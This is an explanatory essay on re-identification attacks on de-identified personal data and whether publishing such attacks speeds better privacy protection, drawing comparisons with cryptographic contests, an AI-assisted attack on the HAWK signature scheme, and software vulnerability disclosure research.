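# Does publishing re-identification attacks speed up better privacy protection?

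## What is a re-identification attack?

A re-identification attack links a record in de-identified data to a named person. Hospitals, insurers, statistics offices and companies keep detailed records about individuals, and researchers, businesses and other agencies want copies. Before handing over copies, the data holder (the agency, company or researcher that releases or shares the data) usually removes the names. The attacker seldom needs to break into anything to restore them, and can often do it just by comparing the released records with another list that includes names.

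De-identification means removing names and other identifying details from personal data, or making those details less precise, before sharing it. For example, a data holder might give a year of birth instead of a full date, or the first three digits of a ZIP code (the US postal code) instead of all five. Data holders have often treated the result as anonymous, meaning no longer about identifiable people. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist whose work started much of this field, distinguished the two in *Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality* (1997). She called data de-identified once the explicit identifiers were gone, and anonymous only if nobody could manipulate or link the data to identify someone. A file can easily be de-identified without being anonymous.

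Re-identification is usually possible because the file still contains quasi-identifiers, details such as a birth date or postcode that do not name a person but help to single them out in combination. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) gives the example of Hampshire, Illinois, where the 1990 census found only two Black women. A medical record that gave one of these women's race, sex and ZIP code, but not her name, would narrow the search in that town to two people.

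Quasi-identifiers are hard to list in advance because which details work as quasi-identifiers depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose a children's hospital releases records showing only age and city, and one patient is 45. Even if thousands of 45-year-olds live in the city, a nurse or clerk may well remember treating or admitting one, and could then identify the record. Sweeney (2002) conceded in *k-Anonymity* that a data holder can misjudge which fields also appear in outside sources, because it cannot know everything each recipient knows.

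The standard attack is linkage, which means matching two datasets on the fields they share. A hospital file might list diagnoses with each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex, and a voter list might give names with the same three fields. If only one hospital record and one voter have a given combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex, the attacker can link the diagnosis to the name.

### The Weld case

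The standard example comes from Massachusetts. The state's Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for state employees, held data on about 135,000 employees and family members, with nearly a hundred fields for each medical encounter. The commission believed the data was anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. It had removed names and addresses but left in each person's full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code.

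In 1997 Sweeney, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, learned of the plans to share the data widely and decided to search it for the governor, William Weld. According to the law professor Paul Ohm, Weld had assured the public that deleting the identifiers protected patients. His birth date and his home address in Cambridge were public knowledge. He was also likely to be in the file, because he had collapsed on stage at a college graduation in May 1996 and spent a night in the hospital while local television replayed the fall.

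Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for $20. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Six of them had Weld's birth date, three of those six were men, and only one of the three lived in Weld's ZIP code. Only one record in the insurance data had the same birth date, sex and ZIP code, so Sweeney could match Weld's name to his medical record, including his diagnoses and prescriptions. According to Ohm, Sweeney then sent the governor's health records to his office.

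In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, Barth-Jones (2012) doubts that the match alone could prove whose record it was, because the voter list covered only about 55% of the city's residents. He grants that the case greatly influenced federal health privacy rules.

Weld was typical of voters on the list in this respect. Sweeney found that 12% of them had a unique birth date, 29% had a unique combination of birth date and sex, and 69% had a unique combination of birth date and five-digit ZIP code. With the full nine-digit ZIP code, the combination was unique for 97% of the list, or 53,033 people.

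### How many people are unique?

What had prompted the experiment was some mental arithmetic, which Sweeney (2015), in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, later set down. There are 365 days in a year, two sexes, and people live about 78 years:

365 × 2 × 78 = 56,940 combinations.

Sweeney puts the average population of a five-digit ZIP code at about 25,000. There are more than twice as many possible combinations of birth date and sex, so most residents should have a combination that no one else in their ZIP code shares.

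Even when there are more combinations than people, some people will share one by chance. If z people fall at random into d equally likely combinations, the chance that nobody else shares yours is about e^(−z/d), a formula worked through in John D. Cook's blog post *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate*. With 25,000 people and 56,940 combinations, it comes to about 64%. Cook used a smaller average population, 9,330, and got 85%. That average gives a tiny rural ZIP code the same weight as a crowded urban one, where far more people live, so it overstates how easy it is to single out the typical American.

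National estimates based on census data show a similar spread. Sweeney's well-known estimate from 2000 was that 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people in the 1990 census, were each likely to be the only person with their combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate and found 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Barth-Jones later applied Golle's method to the 2010 census and got 62%, an unpublished result reported in an annotation on Hypothes.is (2015), a service for commenting on web pages.

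Golle could not explain the gap, but guessed that it arose because the 1990 census gave ages by ZIP code only in coarse bands. That may have played some part, but a reader of Cook's post spotted a better explanation in Sweeney's counting rule. Sweeney divided each ZIP code's residents into age groups and compared the size of each group with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. She counted everyone in a group as likely to be unique if the group was no larger than that number, and no one if it was larger.

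Residents aged 19 to 24 have 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 possible combinations of birth date and sex. If a ZIP code had 4,000 such residents, Sweeney's rule would count all of them as unique, but only about 1,600 would be if their birthdays fell at random. The rule can also undercount. One ZIP code in the study, home to a state university campus in New York, had 4,666 people in this age group, just over the 4,380 limit, so the rule counted none of them as unique, although some surely were. Most Americans lived in groups below the limit, so the rule overcounted overall. In effect, 87% is the share of people whose age group was small enough that everyone in it *could* have been unique.

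Golle estimated how many people actually were unique. He took the number of people of each sex and year of age in every ZIP code area from the census, and assumed that their birthdays were spread evenly across the year. In a group of n people, the expected share whose birthday no one else in the group has is (364/365)^(n−1). That gives 76% for 100 women aged 40 in one ZIP code, and 44% for 300. Adding up such groups across the country gives the percentages in the low sixties, which are the right ones if "unique" means being the only person with that combination.

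Either way, the number depends heavily on how finely the data holder reports each fact:

| Facts released, along with sex | Share of Americans who are unique (Golle, 2000 census) |
|---|---|
| ZIP code and full date of birth | 63.3% |
| ZIP code, month and year of birth | 4.2% |
| ZIP code and year of birth | 0.2% |
| County and full date of birth | 14.8% |

The last row makes the county data look somewhat safer than they are. Golle also found that 43.6% of people share their sex, county and full birth date with at most four others. An attacker who has narrowed a record to five candidates could telephone all five to find the right one. *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, a study of records de-identified under the US health privacy law, calls such a result a "group re-identification" and a match to a single named person a "unique" one.

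People are easier to single out within a smaller area. Year of birth and sex single out almost nobody within a ZIP code, but within a census block, which is often no bigger than a city block, 44% of people have a unique combination of sex and age in years, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022).

To identify a person whose details are unique, an attacker also needs an outside list that names the person and gives the same details correctly. All these percentages are therefore closer to an upper limit on this kind of linkage than to a forecast of how often it will succeed.

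### What an attacker can learn

Strictly, "re-identification" means putting a name to a record, as Sweeney did with Weld's. Two other kinds of discovery can do similar harm, and a defense against one of the three does not always stop the others.

In a membership inference attack, an attacker may learn that a person is in a dataset. Blumenstock and Kohli (2023), in *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services*, describe a 2008 demonstration on a genome study, which compares the DNA of many people to find the genetic causes of a disease. Using only aggregate statistics, the researchers could tell whether a particular person had taken part. The participants they were looking for all had the same disease, so identifying someone as one of them also revealed the diagnosis. How much this matters depends on the dataset. Being on the electoral roll reveals little about a person,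 but being in the customer file of a dating site for married people, which hackers published in 2015, reveals a great deal.

An attacker may also learn a hidden fact about someone without working out which record is theirs. A small made-up medical table in Sweeney's 2002 paper illustrates this, although she printed it for another purpose. Two of its rows describe Black women born in 1965 who live in ZIP codes beginning 0213, and both have hypertension. Someone who knows that a neighbor fits the description and is in the table cannot tell which row is the neighbor's, but still learns that she has hypertension. Other people's data can also reveal facts about someone. According to Blumenstock and Kohli, researchers showed in 2009 that they could infer Facebook users' sexual orientation from their social networks, including users who had chosen not to state it.

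One of these discoveries can lead to another. Once Sweeney had matched Weld to a record, she also knew that he was in the insurance data and what his doctors had prescribed.

### Precision and recall

Attacks can produce wrong matches, and a claim that an attack "worked" can mean very different things. Precision and recall help make the claim specific. Precision is the share of the attacker's claimed matches that are correct. Recall is the share of all matchable people whom the attacker correctly matches.

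Suppose a hospital releases 1,000 records without names. An attacker buys a marketing list that includes 400 of those patients, so the list can be used to match at most 400 records. The attacker accepts a match only when every detail agrees, and claims 100 matches. The hospital checks these against its own files and finds that 80 are right. Precision is therefore 80 out of 100, or 80%, and recall is 80 out of 400, or 20%.

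Now the attacker relaxes the rule and accepts records where one detail disagrees, reasoning that people move house and clerks mistype. The attacker makes 400 claims, of which 200 are right, so recall rises to 50% and precision falls to 50%. An employer snooping on one job applicant would want the strict rule because its claims are more often right, while a fraudster sending thousands of letters might prefer the loose one because it correctly identifies more people.

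The hospital could calculate these figures because it knew the true names. An outside attacker usually doesn't, and may be unable to tell the 80 good matches from the 20 bad ones. Researchers who want to report precision therefore need the data holder, or the people themselves, to confirm the results. The US Census Bureau could check its own results when it simulated an attack on its 2010 statistics. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) reports about 95% precision for one especially exposed group, people who were the only ones of their sex and age bracket in their block, whose race or ethnicity differed from that of most neighbors, and whose block the simulated attacker could reconstruct exactly. High precision does not imply high recall, or vice versa. An attack that names only three people, all correctly, has perfect precision, and those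 three people are identified even if recall is low.

Sweeney published weaknesses like the one in the Massachusetts data because she believed each exposed attack would lead to better protection. The question is whether that has happened, and whether publishing attacks improves protection sooner than regulating data releases or banning re-identification would.

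## What is the argument for publishing attacks?

In a 2015 paper, Sweeney argued that publishing attacks would make it safer for states to share hospital records. She had matched some of the records that Washington State sold to the public with people named in newspaper stories, and the state then restricted access to the detailed version. She still wanted states to share their records, which cover virtually every hospital stay and so let researchers compare, for example, motorcycle injuries in states with and without helmet laws.

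Sweeney describes a cycle in which publishing attacks leads to better protection. Someone publishes a way to re-identify people in data that its holders believed safe. Data holders then change their practices, lawmakers change the rules and researchers work on better techniques. Other people attack the improved version and find what it missed. This repeats until the protection is robust, whether technical, legal or administrative. Sweeney called this "expose-then-improve" and took the idea from encryption, where, by her account, people kept breaking schemes until strong ones emerged.

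The Weld case is an example of an attack followed by better protection. According to Sweeney, the Massachusetts commission had followed the best practice of the time. News of the match reached Washington, D.C., where policymakers were writing the privacy rules under HIPAA, the 1996 US health privacy law. Their rules include a standard called Safe Harbor, which lets a data holder release only the year of a date and the first three digits of a ZIP code, or none of the digits where few people live. Those limits would have prevented the Weld match. Barth-Jones thinks the rules protect patients very effectively, and objects to critics who still cite the Weld case as proof that re-identification is easy.

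### The two views Sweeney opposed

Sweeney was arguing against two law professors who had drawn opposite conclusions from the early attacks. Ohm argued in *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010) that data can be "either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both." Whatever makes a record useful to a researcher also helps an attacker. Ohm borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. If an attacker knows that a woman is exactly two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, publishing that average reveals her height. Ohm thinks regulating so remote a leak would be foolish, but he accepts the general result that no technique can make useful data perfectly private.

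Ohm worried more about matches accumulating. An attacker who links two datasets can use the combined record to identify people in a third, so even matching a person to a list of film ratings brings the attacker closer to a secret that could ruin that person. Ohm therefore wanted regulators to weigh the benefits of sharing data against the harm and, where necessary, reduce the flow of data. He would give special attention to companies with huge collections of linked data, such as credit agencies and search engines.

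In *Tragedy of the Data Commons*, Yakowitz (2011) thought the danger of re-identification was negligible. She knew of no improper re-identification of a research dataset. The only case she found that was not a demonstration of risk involved journalists who matched doctors' court filings to a databank of disciplinary actions to criticize the disciplinary boards. She argued that a snoop or thief has easier options, such as buying consumer data or hacking a computer, while fear of re-identification might lead people to withdraw their records from research that benefits everyone.

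Yakowitz proposed a simple minimum standard. A data holder would remove direct identifiers and then check that every combination of common quasi-identifiers in the file belonged to at least k people (say, five), a rule called k-anonymity. The holder could skip this check if outsiders had no way of knowing who was in the sample. Holders who met the standard would be immune from privacy lawsuits, and anyone who re-identified a person for an improper purpose would face criminal penalties.

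Ohm and Yakowitz disagree partly because they mean different things by "useful." Yakowitz points out that a table of drug purchases by sex can show whether women buy drugs in proportion to how often doctors diagnose them, with no risk of re-identification. Ohm relies on studies that measure usefulness by all the questions a researcher might ask of the original data. Both can be right, because a data holder who knows the question in advance can delete almost everything else, while one who wants researchers to find unexpected patterns has to keep much of the detail that attackers use.

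Sweeney objected that neither view gives anyone a reason to improve the technology. If Ohm is right, she wrote, the natural response is to stop looking for technical fixes, and if Yakowitz is right, existing methods are good enough. Computer scientists had already developed differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what is released, which data holders usually meet by adding random noise. Sweeney thought neither view would encourage people to adopt tools for it, even if they were widely available.

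Sweeney is a little unfair to both Ohm and Yakowitz. Ohm expected some help from newer techniques, including differential privacy and systems that answer researchers' questions without handing over the records. He thought they would be slower and more expensive than deleting names, and would need to be backed by regulation. Yakowitz did want a change in policy, and Sweeney overstates Yakowitz's claim by reporting it as "no actual re-identifications have occurred." But Sweeney has a good case against Yakowitz on incentives, because a data holder that is safe from lawsuits once it meets a fixed minimum has no legal reason to do better. Her case against Ohm is weaker, because a company regulated as he proposed might well pay for a better technique if that let it keep sharing data.

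A published attack challenges both people who think the risk of re-identification is imaginary and people who have given up on technical fixes. It gives the first group a concrete example and, by showing which details made the match possible, gives the second group something specific to work on.

### What silence did, on Sweeney's account

Sweeney says courts, journals and funders kept results like hers from being published for years. She describes a series of early attacks that were never published. The best documented is a case in Illinois.

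In October 1997 the *Southern Illinoisan*, a newspaper in Carbondale, asked the state's Department of Public Health for records of neuroblastoma, a rare childhood cancer, by ZIP code and date of diagnosis, so it could look for clusters of cases. The department refused, and in 1998 it asked Sweeney whether those facts were enough to identify the patients. According to the Illinois Supreme Court in FindLaw's *Southern Illinoisan v. The Illinois Department of Public Health* (2006), she spent about $2,000, mostly on publicly available datasets, and searched them on an ordinary laptop with a spreadsheet program. She gave the correct name for 18 of 20 records, and for each of the other two she gave two names, one of which was right.

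When Sweeney explained her method at the trial in 2002, the judge feared that her testimony could become an "instruction book" and sealed that part of it. The court record confirms the main point of her story. Sweeney also says the order barred her from publishing, but neither the Supreme Court nor the Appellate Court of Illinois, which heard the case earlier (*Southern Illinoisan v. Department of Public Health*, 2004), mentions a ban on publication as such.

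The trial judge nevertheless ordered the department to release the data, on condition that the newspaper did not try to identify anyone, and both higher courts agreed. State law protected facts that tended to lead to a patient's identity. The Supreme Court read this to mean facts that the general public could use to identify patients, and the department had shown only that an expert could. The Appellate Court had asked whether two people in Illinois could repeat Sweeney's work, or two thousand. Publication would have helped to answer that, because others could have tried her method and reported how hard it was. The seal was not the only reason the question went unanswered, since the Appellate Court pointed out that the department could have called other witnesses and did not.

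Secrecy also affected the later debate. Yakowitz cites the Illinois ruling as a rejection of the "myth of easy re-identification." Because the method was secret, she had to guess that Sweeney had linked voter lists to hospital records with detailed birth dates and ZIP codes. She added that HIPAA had since taken such records off the market, which was too optimistic because HIPAA does not bind states that collect and share hospital data. Sweeney reports that only three of the 33 states that did so followed HIPAA's standard.

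Sweeney says that more than 20 academic publications rejected her Weld attack and related population analyses. According to her, computer science venues would not accept an attack without a technical fix, and health policy journals feared that publicity would make data harder to share. She says funders wanted a promise that the results would probably show no risk, or that some promising new technology could solve every problem.

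The number of refusals rests on Sweeney's word, but some facts fit her account. Ohm calls her 87% uniqueness estimate a landmark, yet the version he cites is a working paper from her own laboratory. Her 2002 paper presents the Weld attack together with a technical fix, k-anonymity. *Publication and reproducibility of re-identification results and scientific value*, a workshop page from the Data Privacy Lab, which she directs at Harvard, says that many computer science publications demand a solution. Seven of the 14 comments there oppose the requirement and one supports it, but the page is hardly independent evidence because it comes from her laboratory. Any such barrier was lower by 2008, when a leading security conference published an attack on the film ratings that Netflix had released.

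The Weld attack influenced the HIPAA rules despite the refusals, because policymakers heard about it without a journal article. Expose-then-improve requires that people who can act on an attack learn of it, and academic publication is only one way to inform them. If Sweeney is right, the greater loss was the attacks that few people heard of, including some on survey and pharmaceutical data. She says the lack of published results then helped critics assure the public that there was no risk. In a 2011 review of the field, Khaled El Emam and colleagues found only 14 published attacks.

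### Six conditions

Even if silence about attacks did harm, publishing them would not necessarily help. The cycle works as Sweeney describes only if six things are true.

1. **The data holder learns something new.** The Massachusetts commission had believed its data was anonymous. The Illinois department already suspected a problem and had refused to release the records before it hired Sweeney.

2. **The holder has a reason to act.** The harm from a match falls on the people in the data, not on the holder. Unless a law, a lawsuit, bad publicity or the holder's own conscience makes the weakness costly, the holder can learn of it and do nothing.

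3. **A better method exists.** Otherwise the holder can only carry on as before or stop sharing, which Sweeney did not want. In Princeton CITP's *No silver bullet*, a post from the university's technology policy center, the computer scientist Ed Felten and a colleague wrote that there was no evidence that de-identification works in theory or in practice. If so, the improvement has to come from something else, such as differential privacy or controlled access, which means giving detailed data only to vetted users under conditions.

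4. **The lesson reaches holders whose data nobody attacked.** Researchers can attack only a few datasets. The count of states ignoring the HIPAA standard, made more than a decade after the Weld match, suggests that a lesson can travel slowly to holders whom the law does not oblige to learn it.

5. **Change comes sooner than it would have without publication.** If the holder was about to fix the problem anyway, the attack exposed a weakness to everyone and gained nothing.

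6. **The cycle ends.** Ohm thinks that, for data released to the public, attackers have a permanent advantage. A released file stays the same while the outside information that attackers can match it to keeps growing, so it can become easier to re-identify but never harder. Better techniques cannot help the people in files already released. Sweeney's version leaves a way out, since she allows that the final solution may be legal or administrative. The cycle could end with holders no longer releasing detailed files to the public.

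### Why the timing is hardest to show

The fifth condition is the hardest to test, because showing that a change came *sooner* requires knowing when it would have come if nobody had published the attack. A historian can test most of the others by looking at what happened, including whether the data holder was surprised, what it changed and whether other data holders copied it.

The Weld case shows how hard it is to tell whether publishing an attack changed policy. Congress had passed HIPAA the year before the match, and policymakers were already debating health privacy. The preamble to the privacy rule mentions Sweeney, so the officials who drafted it knew of her work and took it seriously. That is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show whether they would otherwise have allowed full birth dates and ZIP codes, or whether a government statistician would soon have raised the same objection.

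A simple before-and-after count would also be misleading, because researchers tend to attack data that is prominent or obviously weak, and the holders of such data may already be under pressure to change.

A convincing test would compare similar data holders over the same period. American states would suit this test because many release the same kind of hospital data and each sets its own rules. Suppose researchers find the same weakness in 36 states. They publish attacks on 12, warn another 12 privately and do nothing about the rest. Two years later, 9 of the states with published attacks have tightened their releases, compared with 6 of those warned privately and 3 of those left alone. Publishing has apparently led 6 more states to act than doing nothing did, but only 3 more than a private warning did. If all 36 states had tightened their releases by the fifth year, publication would have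 sped up the change without being necessary for it.

The experiment would be hard to run. Researchers could hardly justify leaving patients in the last group exposed for a clean comparison. The groups would also affect each other. Officials in one state might read about an attack on another and tighten their own rules. Publication would then have worked, but the comparison would understate its effect because the gap between the attacked states and the rest would shrink.

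The result of an attack can also be published without the method, as happened in Illinois. *Cancer registry data must be released* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2006) reported that an expert had identified a majority of the patients, but the method stayed secret. About a year after the ruling, Representative Sara Feigenholtz introduced a bill to make certain details in the registry confidential, alone or in combination, and to release data to researchers with the approval of an ethics board (Illinois General Assembly, 2007). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that lawmakers may respond to a known weakness without knowing how to exploit it.

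Nobody can observe what would have happened if a given attack had stayed secret, so in most real cases the evidence for the fifth condition is indirect. That evidence is stronger when the holder names the attack as its reason for changing, when the change follows within weeks or months, and when the holder had shown no sign of planning it beforehand.

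## Did encryption and software security improve because attacks were published?

Sweeney supports the cycle mainly by comparison with encryption. She says today's decisions about which details to delete are as ad hoc as the earliest ciphers were, before published attacks led others to design better ones. Software security is a useful second comparison because researchers have dated many flaws and their repairs, so they can measure whether publicity made a difference.

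### Ciphers and contests

The history of the US government's own ciphers partly fits her account. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), adopted in 1977, used a secret key of 56 binary digits, so an attacker could find the key by trying at most 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, possibilities. That same year the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published an estimate that a $20 million machine could do this in about a day. The government kept the standard anyway, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal standards, began looking for a replacement only in 1997, twenty years after the warning. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that the warning was right by building a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in less than three days.

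Some of the strength of DES also came from secret knowledge. Don Coppersmith, one of its designers at IBM, revealed in 1994 that his team had known of a powerful attack method in the 1970s and had built DES to resist it. Academic researchers did not publish the method until around 1990.

NIST chose the replacement differently, by inviting cryptographers anywhere to submit ciphers and attack each other's. They found weaknesses in several of the 15 entries, and the winner became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. According to Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog by the cryptographer Matthew Green, AES has since withstood every significant attack, including unpublished testing by the National Security Agency.

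Researchers still attack AES, mostly in weakened versions. With its shortest key, AES scrambles the data in ten rounds, and published attacks on seven rounds go back more than a decade. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, used its Claude model to speed up the best of these by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker would still need the victim to encrypt about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which is far from practical. Such results show designers how much safety margin is left without putting anyone's messages at risk.

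NIST has since run similar contests for schemes meant to resist quantum computers, and the designers of weak entries have usually conceded quickly. After Lequesne and Tillich (2018), in *OFFICIAL COMMENT*, posted an attack on an entry called Edon-K, its designer congratulated them and withdrew it. He saw ways to repair it but thought people should spend their time on stronger entries. When Smith-Tone (2023), in another *OFFICIAL COMMENT*, reported that a scheme called 3WISE was insecure, its submitter agreed but left it in the contest, hoping that others would learn from attacking it. A successful attack does not always eliminate a scheme. In February 2026, Le (2026), in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, announced an attack that weakened 8 of the 11 proposed versions of a scheme called SNOVA. Three months later, SNOVA was still on the list in NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance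 to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*.

### HAWK

Another of the nine was HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a browser check a website's identity. HAWK's secret key is a tidy description of a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its public key is a scrambled description of the same grid, and anyone who can work out a tidy description from it can forge signatures.

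Several teams had published partial progress on this problem. In 2024 researchers broke the original mathematical assumption behind HAWK's security by finding a symmetry of the grid that its designers had not allowed for, and the designers amended the assumption. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) then showed that an attacker who knew one more symmetry of a certain kind could at least halve HAWK's security, measured in bits. This would be a huge loss, because each bit doubles the attacker's work, but they did not find such a symmetry.

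Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a version of Claude called Claude Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find the symmetry, build an attack on it and check the result. The supervising researcher was not a specialist in this kind of mathematics. The attack cut the work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the released code takes under four hours on a large server. HAWK's designers had included that version only as a target for attackers. For the next size up, which is meant for real use, the estimate fell from 2^150 steps to 2^108, which is still out of reach.

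Anthropic published the attack on July 28, 2026, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They could have restored its strength by doubling the size of its keys, but small keys were a large part of HAWK's appeal. No one had deployed HAWK, so no user had to change anything.

HAWK is a good example of expose-then-improve, since each published attack made the next one easier and the designers withdrew a weak candidate before anyone relied on it. But it is poor evidence that publicity forces people to act, because Anthropic had shown the designers the attack in June, giving them at least four weeks to check it, and the two sides coordinated the announcement. The attack might also have come out soon without Anthropic. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says that three or four earlier attacks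 had come very close. According to the article, a human reached similar results later the same week.

### Definitions and proofs

Many cryptographers instead credit mathematical definitions and proofs for the strength of modern encryption. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a mathematical definition of secure encryption. Roughly, whatever an eavesdropper can work out after seeing the encrypted message, she could have worked out without it. A public-key scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way can't meet this definition, because an eavesdropper who expects either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both herself and see which result matches. Goldwasser and Micali therefore added randomness to the encryption. They proved that anyone who could break their scheme could also solve a problem in number theory that mathematicians believed to be hard.

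Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell's textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* builds the subject on definitions, clearly stated assumptions and proofs. It treats the older ciphers as ad hoc designs that people trusted because they looked clever, and that attackers eventually broke. On this account, cryptographers had to abandon the cycle Sweeney wants to copy.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because every such proof assumes that some problem is hard, and people trust that assumption mainly because many capable attackers have failed to solve the problem. HAWK had a proof that anyone who could forge signatures could also solve the grid puzzle. Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack*, a text written by Claude, explains that the proof was correct but the puzzle was easier than the designers had thought. AES has no such proof, and its users trust it because cryptographers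 have spent decades publicly trying to break it.

The accounts conflict on whether breaking and repairing is enough to produce strong protection. A designer who learns only that one attack works can block that attack and miss the next. With an agreed definition of security, designers know what they have to rule out and attackers know what counts as a break. Cryptographers accepted the HAWK attack even though it recovered keys only for a practice version. Privacy researchers have had no such agreement. Sweeney says that El Emam and his co-authors set aside 11 of the 14 published re-identification attacks in their review because researchers had carried them out only to demonstrate a risk. Computer scientists have since supplied a formal definition, differential privacy, but most data holders who delete names and coarsen dates do not use it.

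The history of encryption therefore supports a narrower claim than Sweeney's. Published attacks helped most when people agreed on what counted as a break and could test a design before anyone depended on it.

### Does publicity make software companies fix flaws faster?

Software is closer to data releases in one respect, because researchers usually find flaws after people have started using the product. Publishing a flaw warns users and puts pressure on the company or group that makes the software, but it also shows attackers where to look.

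In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared how fast vendors patched public and undisclosed flaws. They used records from CERT, a US center that coordinates reports of software flaws, and SecurityFocus, a site that published them. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of patching an undisclosed flaw on any given day, publication would raise that to about 2.5% and cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

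Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), however, reanalyzed data that the team had shared, covering 2001 to 2003, and found that public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones in the raw numbers. The blog attributes this to finders tending to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fixing dangerous flaws first. It then fitted a statistical model to allow for severity and concluded that patches for private flaws took 35% longer. This seems to misread the model, because a positive coefficient in a model of this type means that patches come sooner. The result therefore implies that vendors patched private flaws at a rate about 35% higher, in line with the raw numbers.

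The blog's model explains little of the variation, and its author calls part of the calculation hand-waving, so it doesn't overturn the published estimate. It does show how much the answer depends on how the analysis handles differences between the flaws that finders publish and those they keep quiet. If a vendor fixes a flaw promptly, the flaw has little time to become public, so slow vendors will tend to have more public flaws even if publicity has no effect on them.

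In an earlier study, the same researchers found that immediate publication made vendors more likely to release a patch at all but also led to more attacks, as Ozment (2005) reports in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*.

### Do the flaws run out?

Faster patches don't necessarily make software safer. If a program contains an almost endless supply of flaws, fixing one barely reduces the attacker's options, as the security engineer Eric Rescorla argued in a workshop paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004).

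Suppose a researcher has found a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher discloses it, attackers learn of it too, and they will attack users who haven't installed the patch. Call the cost of those attacks P. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless a criminal finds the same flaw. Call the chance of that p. The criminal would first use the flaw in secret, at a cost of S, until someone noticed and published it, and then the cost P would follow as well. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

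p × (S + P) > P.

If P is 100 and S is 20, for example, p has to be above 83%. In a program with thousands of undiscovered flaws, the chance that a criminal finds that particular one could be far lower.

Rescorla looked in a government database of flaws for signs that the supply was shrinking. He followed four operating systems and, separately, groups of flaws introduced in the same year. Most showed no clear decline. When he pooled all 1,391 flaws, using a method he thought would exaggerate any decline, half still remained after about two and a half years. He concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery from the data, in which case disclosure would do more harm than good. He left out the argument that embarrassment pushes vendors to write better software, because he knew of no good data for it.

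Using Microsoft's patch announcements and other reports, Ozment found that people often discovered the same flaw independently within a fairly short time, contrary to the claim that this is rare. Keeping a flaw secret is therefore less safe than Rescorla supposed.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) provides better data on the supply of flaws. Ozment and Schechter traced 140 flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for taking security seriously, to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already present in the first version studied, and people reported them less and less often over seven and a half years. The decline was slow, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years for these flaws. The study could not measure how hard people were looking, so some of the decline could reflect waning interest.

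A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports their result. It followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the Firefox browser for nine, and found that both became safer, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Fixes accumulate in old code that nobody rewrites, while new code brings new flaws.

Finding flaws helps only if someone has time to fix them, and AI has made that time scarcer. According to Anthropic, language models now find so many bugs that the people who sort, check and repair them are struggling to keep up. The company expects cryptographers to face the same problem. Claude took about a week to find its attack on seven-round AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

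### Why released data are different

A data holder cannot repair a file that other people already have, whereas a software vendor can send users a patch and a bank can switch to a new cipher. Washington State's 2011 file described 648,384 hospital stays and sold for $50. After Sweeney's attack, the state could restrict who received that level of detail in future, but earlier buyers still had their copies.

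Encryption partly shares this problem. Someone who records encrypted messages today can read them years later if the cipher is broken, and no new cipher will protect the old recordings. But an eavesdropper has to capture the messages, while a data holder gives or sells the file to the people the file needs protection from.

In the example above, the harm from attacks after publication was 100, partly because users gradually installed the patch and attackers ran out of targets. Without a patch, the harm might be 400. If nothing else changed, Rescorla's inequality implies that disclosure would reduce the harm only if p were above 95%.

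Secret re-identification is harder to notice than secret use of a software flaw, though, and this strengthens the case for publication. A criminal who secretly uses a software flaw usually breaks into a closely watched computer sooner or later, and someone notices. Rescorla cites an estimate that this takes about a month on average. A company that re-identifies patients can do it on its own computers with a file it bought legally, and the state would not notice. Patients would be unlikely to trace any harm to the file because, as Sweeney points out, most do not know it exists. Secret use could therefore go on for years. If the harm from secret use were also 400, disclosure would reduce total harm whenever p was above 50%. These numbers are invented, but the chance of rediscovery is probably high for simple linkage attacks, since matching two lists on birth date and ZIP code is an obvious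 thing to try. Sweeney also reports that the main buyers of the state databases were private companies, especially ones that build profiles of individuals.

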